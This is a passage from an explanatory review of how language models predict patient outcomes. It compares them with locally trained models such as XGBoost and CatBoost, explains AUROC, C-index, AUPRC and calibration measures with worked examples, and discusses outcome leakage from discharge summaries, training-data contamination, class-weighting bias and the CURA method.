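A model may be able to explain its prediction without losing much accuracy if its risk estimate still comes from its answer tokens. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to write separate cases for survival and death, then give its answer with no verdict in between. On one intensive-care dataset, this model had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.864 for a model fine-tuned to answer without any reasoning. A model trained to argue only for the correct outcome reached 0.838, even with ten runs per patient.

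### A comparison of two patients

A model can instead read two records and predict which patient will die first. Wei and colleagues' method, LLMSurvival, is based on such comparisons. It is trained on outcome data, which can include some censored patients. If one patient had a fracture after two years and another had none in four years of follow-up, the pair can be used because the order is known, even though the second patient's time to fracture is unknown.

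Suppose the model judges that the woman in intensive care will die before 70 of 100 reference patients. This ranks her against them, but her risk of death could be 5% in a healthy cohort or 60% in a very ill one. The probability attached to each comparison is the chance that one patient dies before the other. To turn the ranking into a risk, someone has to fit the scores to how often patients actually died.

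### Token-based against written-out probabilities

*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of probability using six open-weight models and five datasets. Four datasets contained medical exam questions, and the fifth contained questions about facts in hospital notes, such as whether a patient smoked. Every question had two possible answers. The table gives the AUROCs for the American licensing exam and the hospital notes.

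| Model | Exam, written-out | Exam, token-based | Notes, written-out | Notes, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Mistral Large | 0.918 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.932 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.966 |

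Token-based probabilities did better than written-out ones in 29 of the 30 comparisons, by up to 0.08. (The paper's text names Llama as the exception on the licensing exam, but its figures show that it was Qwen2.) The gap was generally larger for smaller models. The models usually rounded their written-out probabilities to the nearest tenth, and sometimes gave their own answer a less than 50% probability of being right.

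These questions already had answers, so the results may not apply to prognosis. The advantage also doesn't hold for every medical task. Gao and colleagues asked two models whether patients had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, based on their vital signs and laboratory results. The average AUROC was 0.499 for token-based probabilities and 0.509 for written-out ones, so neither was better than guessing. A conventional model trained on the same data did better than either.

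Both models in that study are now old, and newer ones can do far better with written-out risks. Jang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.839 for GPT-5.1 when it wrote out the risk of death in hospital, but only 0.722 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. Outside medicine, results differ on which kind of probability is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the better kind can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

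Gu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the commercial services for Claude and Gemini did not give users token probabilities. Researchers studying such a model have to rely on the percentages it writes out or on its answers to the same question asked several times.

### Models trained on medical codes

Some prognostic models use a transformer, the same kind of neural network as a language model, but their tokens are medical codes instead of ordinary text. The codes represent diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, arranged in the order they entered the patient's record. Developers train the model to predict either the next code in the record or codes they have hidden.

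One example is CLMBR-T-Base, which Hegselmann and colleagues compared with text-based models. It has 141 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as the text-based models, and its developers trained it on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. Unlike next-token training on internet text, training on these records exposes the model to what tends to happen to patients over time. Turning its embedding into a risk estimate still requires a regression fitted to outcomes. Text embeddings with the same kind of regression had almost the same average AUROC (0.774, against 0.769 for CLMBR-T-Base), though the leaked length of stay may have raised their score.

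A code-sequence model cannot use a doctor's notes, and it depends on how a hospital assigns its codes. Hegselmann and colleagues argue that such models are hard to move between hospitals because coding standards vary and few developers can get records from many sites. They replace each code with a description in words, so a general language model can process the record without training on that hospital's codes.

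## Ranking patients by risk, and how leaked information inflates the result

Studies usually test first whether a language model's predicted risks rank patients in the right order, regardless of how the model produces them. They measure this with the AUROC, the C-index or the area under the precision-recall curve.

### AUROC and the C-index

The AUROC pairs every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not. A model earns one point for each pair in which the patient with the outcome has the higher risk, and half a point for a tie:

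AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 50% and 20%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 30%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient at 50% outranks all three survivors, for 3 points. The other patient who died outranks one survivor, ties with another and ranks below the third, for 1.5 points. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75.

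The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". As a doctor lowers the level of risk at which she acts, the curve plots the share of patients who died that she flags (vertical axis) against the share of survivors she flags by mistake (horizontal axis). The area under the curve always equals the result of counting pairs.

An AUROC needs a yes-or-no outcome for every patient, and a censored patient may not have one. The C-index gets around this by asking only which of two patients had the event first, and it leaves out pairs where nobody can tell. Here are four invented patients from a fracture clinic:

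| Patient | What happened | Stated risk | Half the stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fracture after 1 year | 30% | 15% |
| B | No fracture by her last visit, at 2 years (censored) | 20% | 10% |
| C | Fracture after 3 years | 40% | 20% |
| D | Fracture after 5 years | 10% | 5% |

Four patients make six pairs. B's follow-up ended at two years, so we can't tell whether she had a fracture before C or D did. We therefore exclude B–C and B–D, which leaves A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D. The model orders three of these correctly. It gets A–C wrong because it assigned C the higher risk, although A's fracture came first. The C-index is 3 / 4, or 0.75.

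Halving the risks, as in the last column, does not change the result of any comparison, so the C-index is still 0.75. It does not change an AUROC either.

Heavy censoring leaves few pairs for calculating the C-index. In Wei and colleagues' fracture cohort, 93% of people were censored, so about 86% of all possible pairs consist of two censored people and cannot be used.

### Precision and recall

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will die, and a model flags 100 patients, including 16 of the 20. Its recall, the share of deaths it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who die, is only 16%, so about five in six alerts are false alarms. The model still looks excellent on a receiver operating characteristic curve, because it wrongly flags only 84 of the 980 survivors, or 9%.

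The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the model's average precision as it flags more patients, until it has flagged every patient who died. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of patients with the outcome, which is 0.02 in this example. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be good here but worse than guessing in a group where 70% of patients have the outcome, so AUPRCs from cohorts with different outcome rates are not comparable.

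### Zero-shot models against locally trained ones

These studies usually compare the language model with gradient-boosted trees. Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They learn only from local patients with known outcomes.

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared CatBoost with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at two hospitals. The models predicted which inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and which emergency patients at a Boston hospital would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The language models made predictions for 1,500 patients at each hospital. The table gives the AUROCs.

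| Model | Discharge (Vanderbilt) | Intensive care (Boston) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained locally | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.629 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4, shown five similar patients | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.537 | 0.517 |

The gap is very wide, but the Vanderbilt task favoured the tree-based models. Many of its inputs came from the audit log, which records what staff do in a patient's electronic file. Brown and colleagues kept the 15 log measures that were most useful to a CatBoost model. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned from general text how such measures relate to discharge the next day. In both tasks, they also wrote missing numbers as −1, which a language model might mistake for a real value. GPT-4 has also long been superseded, so these figures are not enough to determine how current language models compare.

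A larger contest came in November 2025. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, tested 15 language models, including GPT-o1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, against six kinds of trained model on seven outcomes. All the patients had been in intensive care in Boston. The trained models ran with default settings, so they had no special tuning. These are the best AUROCs on each side for five of the outcomes, from the older MIMIC-III data:

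| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Best trained model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 29.1% | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 46.9% | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 69.5% | 0.734 | 0.646 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.733 | 0.523 |

The language models beat the trained models only once, on AUPRC for early admission to intensive care. A Gemini Flash model scored 0.854 and the best trained model scored 0.847, while guessing would have scored about 0.695. The same Gemini model did clearly worse on AUROC. Its small lead on AUPRC is also weak evidence that it can predict outcomes. Every patient in the study went to intensive care, and the inputs included measurements from the first 24 hours, by which time it was already settled whether the patient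 had arrived there within 12 hours.

The readmission results are also odd because 13 of the 15 language models had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to give higher risks to patients who were not readmitted. This is probably because more than a quarter of these patients died in hospital, and the test seems to have counted them as "not readmitted". A language model that gives the sickest patients the highest risks will then give high readmission risks to many patients who died. A model trained on the data can learn that the sickest patients are rarely readmitted.

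### Ample data and scarce data

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to language models. It tested 15 of them, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the models' performance depended on whether the input was a table of measurements or a doctor's notes.

On tabular data, the trained models outperformed the language models when there was plenty of training data. AdaCare, a neural network designed for health records, had an AUROC of 0.943 for death in hospital after training on 8,750 patients, compared with 0.860 for GPT-4o, the best language model. When AdaCare was trained on only ten patients, five who died and five who survived, its AUROC fell to 0.800.

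The abstract describes this as language models surpassing conventional ones when data are scarce, which is fair with some reservations. Zhu and colleagues count GPT-4o's 0.860 as zero-shot, but the prompt included a worked example. Without the example, GPT-4o scored 0.762, below AdaCare's 0.800. The test set had 200 patients, of whom 17 died, so all these figures are rough. The preprint of *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard deviation of 0.06 for AdaCare's ten-patient result. Among covid patients from Tongji Hospital in China, CatBoost reached 0.994 with only ten training patients, ahead of every language model.

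A language model's apparent advantage also depends heavily on how well the competing model performs. In the preprint, XGBoost reached only 0.646 for death in hospital with all 8,750 training patients, and GPT-4o beat it easily. In REACT-LLM, XGBoost reached 0.909 for the same outcome at the same hospital. The two studies chose patients and prepared inputs differently, but the first comparison alone would give a poor impression of XGBoost.

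When Zhu and colleagues tested models on clinical notes, the large language models performed best. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital from everything that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours after admission. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898. The best of the other models was GatorTron, a smaller and older kind of language model that reads text but does not generate it, which reached 0.880 after fine-tuning on local patients.

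This is the study's best evidence for zero-shot prediction, because the notes come before the outcome, but it is still limited. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so each death accounts for a twentieth of the AUROC. If DeepSeek-R1 had ranked one of those patients at the bottom instead of the top, its AUROC would have dropped by 0.05 and it would have scored below GatorTron. GatorTron's input was also limited to 512 tokens, while the prompted models could take up to 8,192, so some of the gap may come from text that GatorTron never received.

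### Tests from late 2026

Newer tests have not produced a clear winner. *HERMES*, a September 2026 study of hospital notes, tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, zero-shot and reported AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.72 for death in hospital in two versions of MIMIC, and 0.50 for readmission in both. *HERMES* concludes that zero-shot reasoning cannot replace task-specific training "regardless of model scale", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports that two zero-shot models, with 1.7 billion and 70 billion weights, performed far worse than every trained model on Boston records, and that asking them to reason step by step made their ranking worse.

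The exception is MedJev, a model with 9 billion weights that gives a probability without writing any text. In *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026), its predictions of death in hospital, made 24 hours after admission, had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost trained on local patients. It predicted readmission about as well as trained models did, but was worse at predicting which emergency patients would need admission (0.745 against 0.809).

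None of these studies tested any of the strongest models available in late 2026, so how those models would compare is still unknown. Results can also be closer for single diseases than in the general comparisons. For patients with bleeding in the brain, *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports 0.913 for XGBoost and 0.874 for a zero-shot model. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, GPT-based models ranked patients about as well as FUNC, an established clinical score.

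Across these studies, zero-shot models do best at predicting death. In REACT-LLM, most had AUROCs above 0.8 for death, and the best general model that Jiang and colleagues compared with Lang1 reached 0.94. Zero-shot models do much worse at predicting long stays, discharge and admission. This may be because medical text describes causes of death at length, whereas a hospital's decisions about beds depend on local habits that are rarely written down.

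### What a discharge summary gives away

The highest AUROCs in *ClinicRealm* are for death in hospital, at 0.979 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.976 for GPT-5. These would be surprisingly accurate predictions, given that SAPS-II had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86 in the later tests described above.

These figures are based on discharge summaries, which doctors write after the patient has died or gone home. A summary may record that the team stopped treatment, or that the patient should see a surgeon in two weeks. A model that uses such passages is detecting an outcome that has already happened.

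This is leakage, meaning the input contains information nobody would have at the time of prediction. Zhu and colleagues tried to limit it by deleting words that state the outcome, such as "expired" and "deceased". That removes the most explicit statements but leaves the rest of the account of what happened to the patient. The prompt, reproduced in the preprint, includes a sample answer about an invented patient. Its reasoning mentions a move to a palliative care ward and the results of a goals-of-care discussion, and it ends with a 90% risk of death.

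The researchers write that discharge summaries "contain inherent temporal leakage" and describe the task as classifying documents. But in the abstract they say only that language models "decisively outperform" fine-tuned ones on clinical notes, and they prompt the models for the likelihood that the patient will not survive the current stay. Someone who reads the abstract and then looks up the best score, 0.98, could easily think it measures how well a model forecasts death.

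The results suggest a leak. Gemma 3, a model with only 4 billion weights, had an AUROC of 0.966 from the summaries but 0.635 from tables of measurements. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.920 when Zhu and colleagues gave it the measurements as well as the summary. No model had an AUROC above 0.908 with notes from the first 24 hours. Those notes came from an older database with different patients, so the leak may not explain the whole difference.

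Predicting readmission from a discharge summary is legitimate in principle, since doctors have the summary before the patient can return. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 on this task, and the best fine-tuned GatorTron scored 0.760. But the 200 test patients include the 17 who died in hospital, and the study counts a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If the 17 were counted under that rule, they make up about a third of the 53 patients labelled as readmitted, and a model could raise its score by identifying patients who had already died.

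### Leaks in tables

Structured data also leak information about the outcome. *ClinicRealm*'s tables cover the whole hospital stay, with the most detail for the final seven days. For a patient who died, they can include blood pressures from the last hours of life. AdaCare's 0.943 is therefore inflated in the same way as the 0.98, though probably by less, and neither is comparable with the result of a score such as SAPS-II, which uses only data from the first day.

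Wang and colleagues restricted drugs, vital signs and laboratory results to the first 24 hours, but they also gave the models 65 diagnoses and 27 procedures as yes-or-no entries. If these came from the hospital's billing codes, staff assigned them after discharge, and a code for cardiac arrest could record an event from the patient's last day. Both the language models and the trained models had this information, but the trained models may have gained more from it because they could learn from thousands of patients which codes were associated with death.

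Some leaks are much harder to notice. Lee and colleagues predicted which patients would be admitted, using data available two hours after arrival in the emergency department. They had to remove certain demographic fields that exist only for admitted patients, because the presence of such a field reveals the admission, whatever the field contains. Lee and colleagues also removed administrative codes and, for the predictions made at 24 hours, diagnoses with a discharge date. The leak of length of stay in Hegselmann and colleagues' study was a similar accident.

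The remedy for leakage from notes is to use only those written at admission or on the first day. But if a study includes a patient who died 20 hours after admission, a nurse's note from the first 24 hours may still describe the death. Lee and colleagues avoided this by including only patients who were still in hospital at 24 hours.

### Contamination

Contamination means that the language model's training text included data about the test patients. Even if the inputs contain no leaked information, the model could recall an outcome instead of predicting it. Researchers can find an input leak by reading the inputs carefully. Contamination is harder to rule out because the developers of models such as GPT-5 do not publish their training text.

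When models are compared, an input leak can help every model that receives the input, including XGBoost, whereas contamination helps only a model whose training data included the test patients.

The likelihood that a model saw the test data in training depends on the dataset. The Tongji covid records are on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, where anyone collecting training text could copy them. MIMIC is less exposed because researchers have to sign an agreement to get it, but it has been in circulation for years. In *ClinicRealm*, the known overlap favours GatorTron, whose developers trained it partly on MIMIC-III notes, possibly including those of the test patients, yet the prompted models still outperformed it. Nobody outside the companies that developed the prompted models knows whether their training data also included those notes.

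Lee and colleagues adapted MedJev on MIMIC-IV notes, which include discharge summaries, before testing it on MIMIC-IV patients. If the notes included test patients' summaries, the model had already been trained on how their stays ended, and its narrow win over XGBoost would mean little. Even if those patients were left out, training on one hospital's notes gives the model an advantage at that hospital that an ordinary zero-shot model lacks.

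One safeguard is to test models on data published after their training text ends. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, did this with GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, and Llama 3.3, whose text ends in December 2023. Their three datasets appeared between January 2024 and March 2025. Only one concerns prognosis. It covers 1,205 patients who came to an emergency department with sepsis, 191 of whom died within 30 days. The other two concern diagnosis, specifically the spread of stomach cancer and the type of leukaemia.

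Bigan and Dufour put 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes into the language models' prompts, trained five conventional models on the same patients, and tested all the models on 400 others. For sepsis, the language models ranked patients significantly better than the conventional ones with 10 or 20 training patients. Averaged over the three datasets, they were ahead with fewer than 50. This supports *ClinicRealm*'s finding about scarce data, without the worry about contamination. The language models have an advantage because a sample of ten sepsis patients may contain only one death, from which a conventional model can learn almost nothing, while a language model has already learned that a high lactate is a bad sign. Both authors work at the company TinyPred, and the test has not been repeated with newer models.

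Private records offer another safeguard. Brown and colleagues' Vanderbilt data are not public, and GPT-4 did poorly on them, though the audit-log inputs may explain much of that. Markus and Seinen's *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models* gives a fairer comparison, using Dutch general practitioners' records that researchers can access only with approval. It compares a logistic regression trained on three quarters of the patients with Qwen3-30B, used zero-shot. Both models received each patient's age, sex and 47 yes-or-no findings, such as high blood pressure or a steroid prescription.

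The regression had an AUROC of 0.841 for dementia within five years, compared with 0.742 for Qwen3. For heart failure or stroke in people with type 2 diabetes, the figures were 0.779 and 0.684. Qwen3 often repeated the same few percentages, which left many patients tied. It is also a fairly small model, and a list of 47 findings contains little of the detail that a language model might interpret better than a regression.

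## Calibration: whether stated risks match what happens

Researchers check calibration by comparing stated risks with how often patients actually died. This comparison is needed because a good AUROC does not show whether a woman in intensive care has a 40% or a 14% risk of death, and her doctors might make different decisions depending on which is right.

### Intercept, slope and curve

Calibration in the large compares the average stated risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. SAPS-II was poorly calibrated in this sense in Norway, where far fewer patients died than its 1993 formula predicted.

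The calibration intercept makes the same comparison in log-odds. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, calculate it by fitting this equation to the test patients, where *p* is the stated risk and *a* is the only number to be fitted:

logit(observed risk) = *a* + logit(*p*)

An intercept of 0 means the stated risks are right on average, and a negative intercept means they are too high. At −1, the true odds are about 37% of the stated odds.

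The calibration slope, *b*, comes from a second fit:

logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, that is, too close to 0% or 100%. If the slope *b* is 0.5 and the intercept *a* is 0, patients given a 90% risk have the outcome 75% of the time, and patients given a 10% risk have it 25% of the time. This often happens with new patients when a model has memorised details of its training patients.

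A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the stated risk, either for groups of patients or as a smooth line. It can show errors that the other measures average out. A model might be accurate for the many patients with a stated risk below 20% but greatly overestimate the risk for the few above 20%, who are often the patients a doctor is deciding about.

All four measures need a stated probability, so they cannot be applied directly to the unscaled output of Wei and colleagues' LLMSurvival.

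### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often report a single number instead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into bins by stated risk, usually ten bins of equal width. It then averages the gaps between stated and observed risk, weighting each bin by its number of patients:

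ECE = Σ (*n*_bin / *n*) × |average stated risk in the bin − observed frequency in the bin|

Lower is better for both measures, but neither separates out the errors that change treatment decisions. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for 900 patients, and 45 die, as predicted. For another 100 patients it predicts a 60% risk, but 30 die. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.30, or only 0.03. Yet a doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 50% would treat all 100 in the second group, whose actual risk is 30%.

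The ECE is low because 90% of the patients are in the accurate bin. The ECE also ignores the direction of the error. If the model had given those 100 patients a 30% risk and 60 had died, the ECE would still be 0.03, but the doctor would now leave very ill patients untreated. A model that gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 7.5% would have an ECE of 0 but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

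The Brier score in this example is 0.073. Correcting the stated risk of 60% to 30% would lower it only to 0.064, because most of the score comes from not knowing which patients in each group will die. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2025) describes the Brier score as a joint measure of discrimination and calibration, so a better score may come from better ranking alone.

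The Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. If a share π of patients have the outcome, predicting a risk of π for every patient gives a Brier score of π(1 − π). This is 0.25 for an outcome that affects half of patients and 0.0099 for one that affects 1%. A model that scores 0.015 on the rarer outcome therefore does worse than predicting a 1% risk for everyone, even though its score is close to the perfect score of 0.

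The Brier score and ECE can move in opposite directions. In *VISTA*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that helps Qwen3.5 models read charts of intensive-care measurements. In the 4-billion-parameter version, training raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.625 to 0.744 and improved the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.140. The ECE got slightly worse, from 0.038 to 0.044, so the better Brier score reflects better ranking.

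For death in hospital, the untrained model with 9 billion weights had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73. An error that large is possible only if the model gave most patients a very high risk of death. Gao and colleagues point out that answer-token probabilities can reflect a model's preference for one answer over another. Training lowered the ECE to 0.067 with one version of the add-on and 0.028 with another, although both had Brier scores of about 0.092.

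### Correcting the risks

Logistic recalibration is the standard remedy for wrong absolute risks. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, it converts each stated risk *p* into a new one:

logit(*p*_new) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Researchers fit *a* and *b* on patients with known outcomes and then apply the formula to new patients. The formula leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as *b* is positive.

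DIASENTINEL, the diabetes model by Shueh and colleagues, needed this correction because its average predicted risk was 21.3%, but only 6.0% of patients developed diabetes. Of the 875 patients it gave a risk of 50% or more, only 16% developed the disease.

The two averages are enough for a rough correction. A risk of 21.3% corresponds to odds of 0.271, and 6.0% corresponds to 0.064, so the stated odds are about 4.24 times too high. Dividing a patient's odds by 4.24 is the same as subtracting 1.44 from the log-odds. For a patient with a stated risk of 40%, the calculation is:

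- odds before: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667
- odds after: 0.667 / 4.24 = 0.157
- corrected risk: 0.157 / 1.157 = 13.6%, or about 14%

*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* describes a similar correction for children at two Kenyan hospitals, which adjusted only the intercept.

This shift is only approximate because the relationship between log-odds and risk is not linear. Suppose 80% of patients had a stated risk of 10% and the other 20% had a stated risk of 66.5%, which again averages 21.3%. Dividing everyone's odds by 4.24 gives risks of 2.6% and 31.9%, which average 8.4% instead of 6.0%. The right divisor for these patients is about 6.5. It depends on how the stated risks are spread out, so fitting it requires individual patients' risks and outcomes.

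The formula that Shueh and colleagues fitted turns 40% into about 12%. Its slope is almost exactly 1, so nearly all of the correction is a shift. After recalibration, the stated risks matched the outcomes well in the three groups the hospital uses for screening:

| Recalibrated risk | Patients | Average stated risk | Developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% or more | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| 3.5% to 5.6% | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
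| Below 3.5% | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

These results probably make the calibration look slightly better than it is. The table covers 4,982 patients, but the strict test used only half of them, and the formula seems to have been fitted on the other half. The top group is also very broad, since it includes all 875 patients with a raw risk above 50%. The formula turns a raw risk of 50% into 17%, so each of these patients would get at least 17%, slightly more than the 16% who developed diabetes.

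The Brier score is little help in judging calibration here. On the 2,491 patients in the strict test, it was 0.054 for the language model, 0.053 for XGBoost and 0.057 for a logistic regression, all after the same kind of recalibration. Assigning every patient a risk of 6.0% would give a score of about 0.056.

### Why weighting rare outcomes inflates risks

Some developers repeat the patients with a rare outcome during training, or discard most of the others. They worry that a model trained on the original data could label everyone as low risk and still be right 99% of the time if the outcome affects 1% of patients.

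Weighting changes the risks in a predictable way. Suppose a share π of patients with identical records have the outcome, and each of them counts *w* times. The average loss for a stated risk *p* is then proportional to

−[*w*π ln *p* + (1 − π) ln(1 − *p*)]

This is lowest when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × π / (1 − π)

The model therefore learns odds that are *w* times too high. If 0.88% of patients have the outcome and the developer gives them the same total weight as the rest, *w* is about 113. A patient whose true risk is 5% then gets a stated risk of 86%. Dividing the odds by *w*, or subtracting ln *w* from the log-odds, corrects this. Here ln *w* is 4.72, and subtracting it returns the stated risk to 5%.

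Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found almost exactly this effect in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This is diagnosis, but the arithmetic is the same. Their training data had 518 women with cancer and 2,177 without, so balancing the groups should multiply the estimated odds of cancer by 4.2 and give an intercept of −1.44. The measured intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 without it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. Balancing caught more cancers at a cut-off of 50%, but so did lowering the cut-off to 19% without balancing.

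Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several types of model. Balancing left the AUROC about the same or slightly lower and usually worsened the Brier score. One task used gradient-boosted trees to predict death within 48 hours in intensive care. This outcome followed 4.6% of patient days.

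| Training data | AUROC | Brier | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.034 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Deaths repeated until balanced | 0.88 | 0.037 | −0.91 | 0.66 |
| Survivors discarded until balanced | 0.88 | 0.155 | −3.16 | 0.91 |

Balancing should produce an intercept of −3.03. Discarding survivors gave an intercept close to this, but repeating deaths did not, probably because the trees fitted the repeated patients too closely and gave new patients lower risks. Subtracting 3.03 from the log-odds of the model trained on repeated deaths would make its risks far too low, and no shift can correct its slope of 0.66. Fitting the correction on new patients is safer than calculating it from the weights.

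Standard recalibration may not fully correct models trained on balanced data. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which it did not, and they advise training on the original data whenever possible.

### CURA

In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve calibration during training instead of correcting the risks afterwards. They used MIMIC-IV discharge summaries to predict five outcomes: death within 7 days and within 30 days of discharge, death in hospital, an intensive-care stay of more than a day, and discharge within 12 hours of admission. The last three are hardly forecasts, because doctors write the summary at the end of the stay.

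The three base models were BioGPT, with 347 million weights, and BioClinicalBERT and ClinicalBERT, with about 110 million each. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the outcome, then froze it and passed its embeddings to 32 small neural networks, whose predictions they averaged. The baseline trained these networks with a class-weighted cross-entropy loss, and CURA added two terms to that loss.

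The first term compares the model's uncertainty about a patient with its error. Let *c* be the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The uncertainty *u* is 0 for a stated risk of 0% or 100%, and 1 for a risk of 50%:

*u* = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)] / ln 2

The term added to the loss is

−0.5 × [(1 − *c*) ln *u* + *c* ln(1 − *u*)]

The loss is large when the model states a risk near 0% or 100% and the opposite outcome occurs. A patient with a stated risk of 5% adds 0.19 to the loss if she lives and 0.60 if she dies.

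The second term uses similar patients. For each patient, the method finds the 100 or 200 training patients with the closest embeddings and calculates the share who had the outcome, *q*. It then adds the cross-entropy between the stated risk and *q*, with a weight *v* that is highest when the neighbours' outcomes are evenly mixed. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing the recorded outcome *y* with a softer target:

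target = (*y* + *vq*) / (1 + *v*)

CURA had a better Brier score than the baseline for all five outcomes and all three base models. The table shows the results for BioGPT. Its last column gives the Brier score for assigning every patient the average risk, calculated from the published outcome rates.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Baseline Brier | CURA Brier | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
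| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care over 1 day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

For 7-day death, CURA cut the Brier score by about half, to 0.015, but this was still worse than giving every patient a risk of 0.88%, the overall death rate. The same is true of the other four outcomes and the other two base models. Some of the remaining error for 7-day death must come from risks that are too high, because underestimates alone cannot produce a score above 0.0088, the score from giving everyone a risk of 0%.

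The baseline's class weighting probably explains a good part of the gain, because weighting inflates predicted risks. The two rival methods in the study, which average several sets of networks or several randomised runs of one, were also class-weighted. The first added term has no class weight in its published formula, so the 99% of patients who survived dominate it, and it may partly cancel the weighting. Doubling its strength lowered the Brier score further, to 0.012. Wang and colleagues did not test a model trained without class weights, so the size of this effect is unknown.

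The second term's contribution is harder to explain because its weight *v* is never more than 0.01. For a survivor whose neighbours died 10% of the time, the target moves from 0 to about 0.0005, yet adding this term alone lowered the Brier score for 7-day death from 0.032 to 0.023.

The study did not test simple recalibration either, and the published results suggest that it would have done better than CURA. The average cross-entropy loss for 7-day death was 0.120 for the baseline and 0.075 for CURA, but giving everyone a risk of 0.88% would produce a loss of 0.050. Logistic recalibration can make that same constant prediction by setting *b* to 0, so with about 323,000 hospital stays to fit it on, its loss should be about 0.050 or lower even when applied to the baseline.

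With BioGPT, CURA raised the AUROC for 7-day death from 0.852 to 0.892, a gain that recalibration could not have reproduced. The first added term accounts for the whole gain. With the other two base models, the AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

Wang and colleagues also report that CURA reduced "false reassurance" in four of the five tasks. False reassurance is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model rated as low risk with low uncertainty. Their uncertainty limit corresponds to a stated risk below about 1.3%, which for 7-day death includes a patient at the average risk of 0.88%. Some patients below that limit will die even if the model's risks are perfectly accurate, so a lower rate of false reassurance does not necessarily mean better calibration.

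### Survprompt

Zero-shot prediction avoids the distortion that class weights can cause, but the model's risks are not fitted to local outcomes. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Its method, Survprompt, turns each patient's record into a short description and asks the model for the patient's chance of being alive at 21 points over the next ten years.

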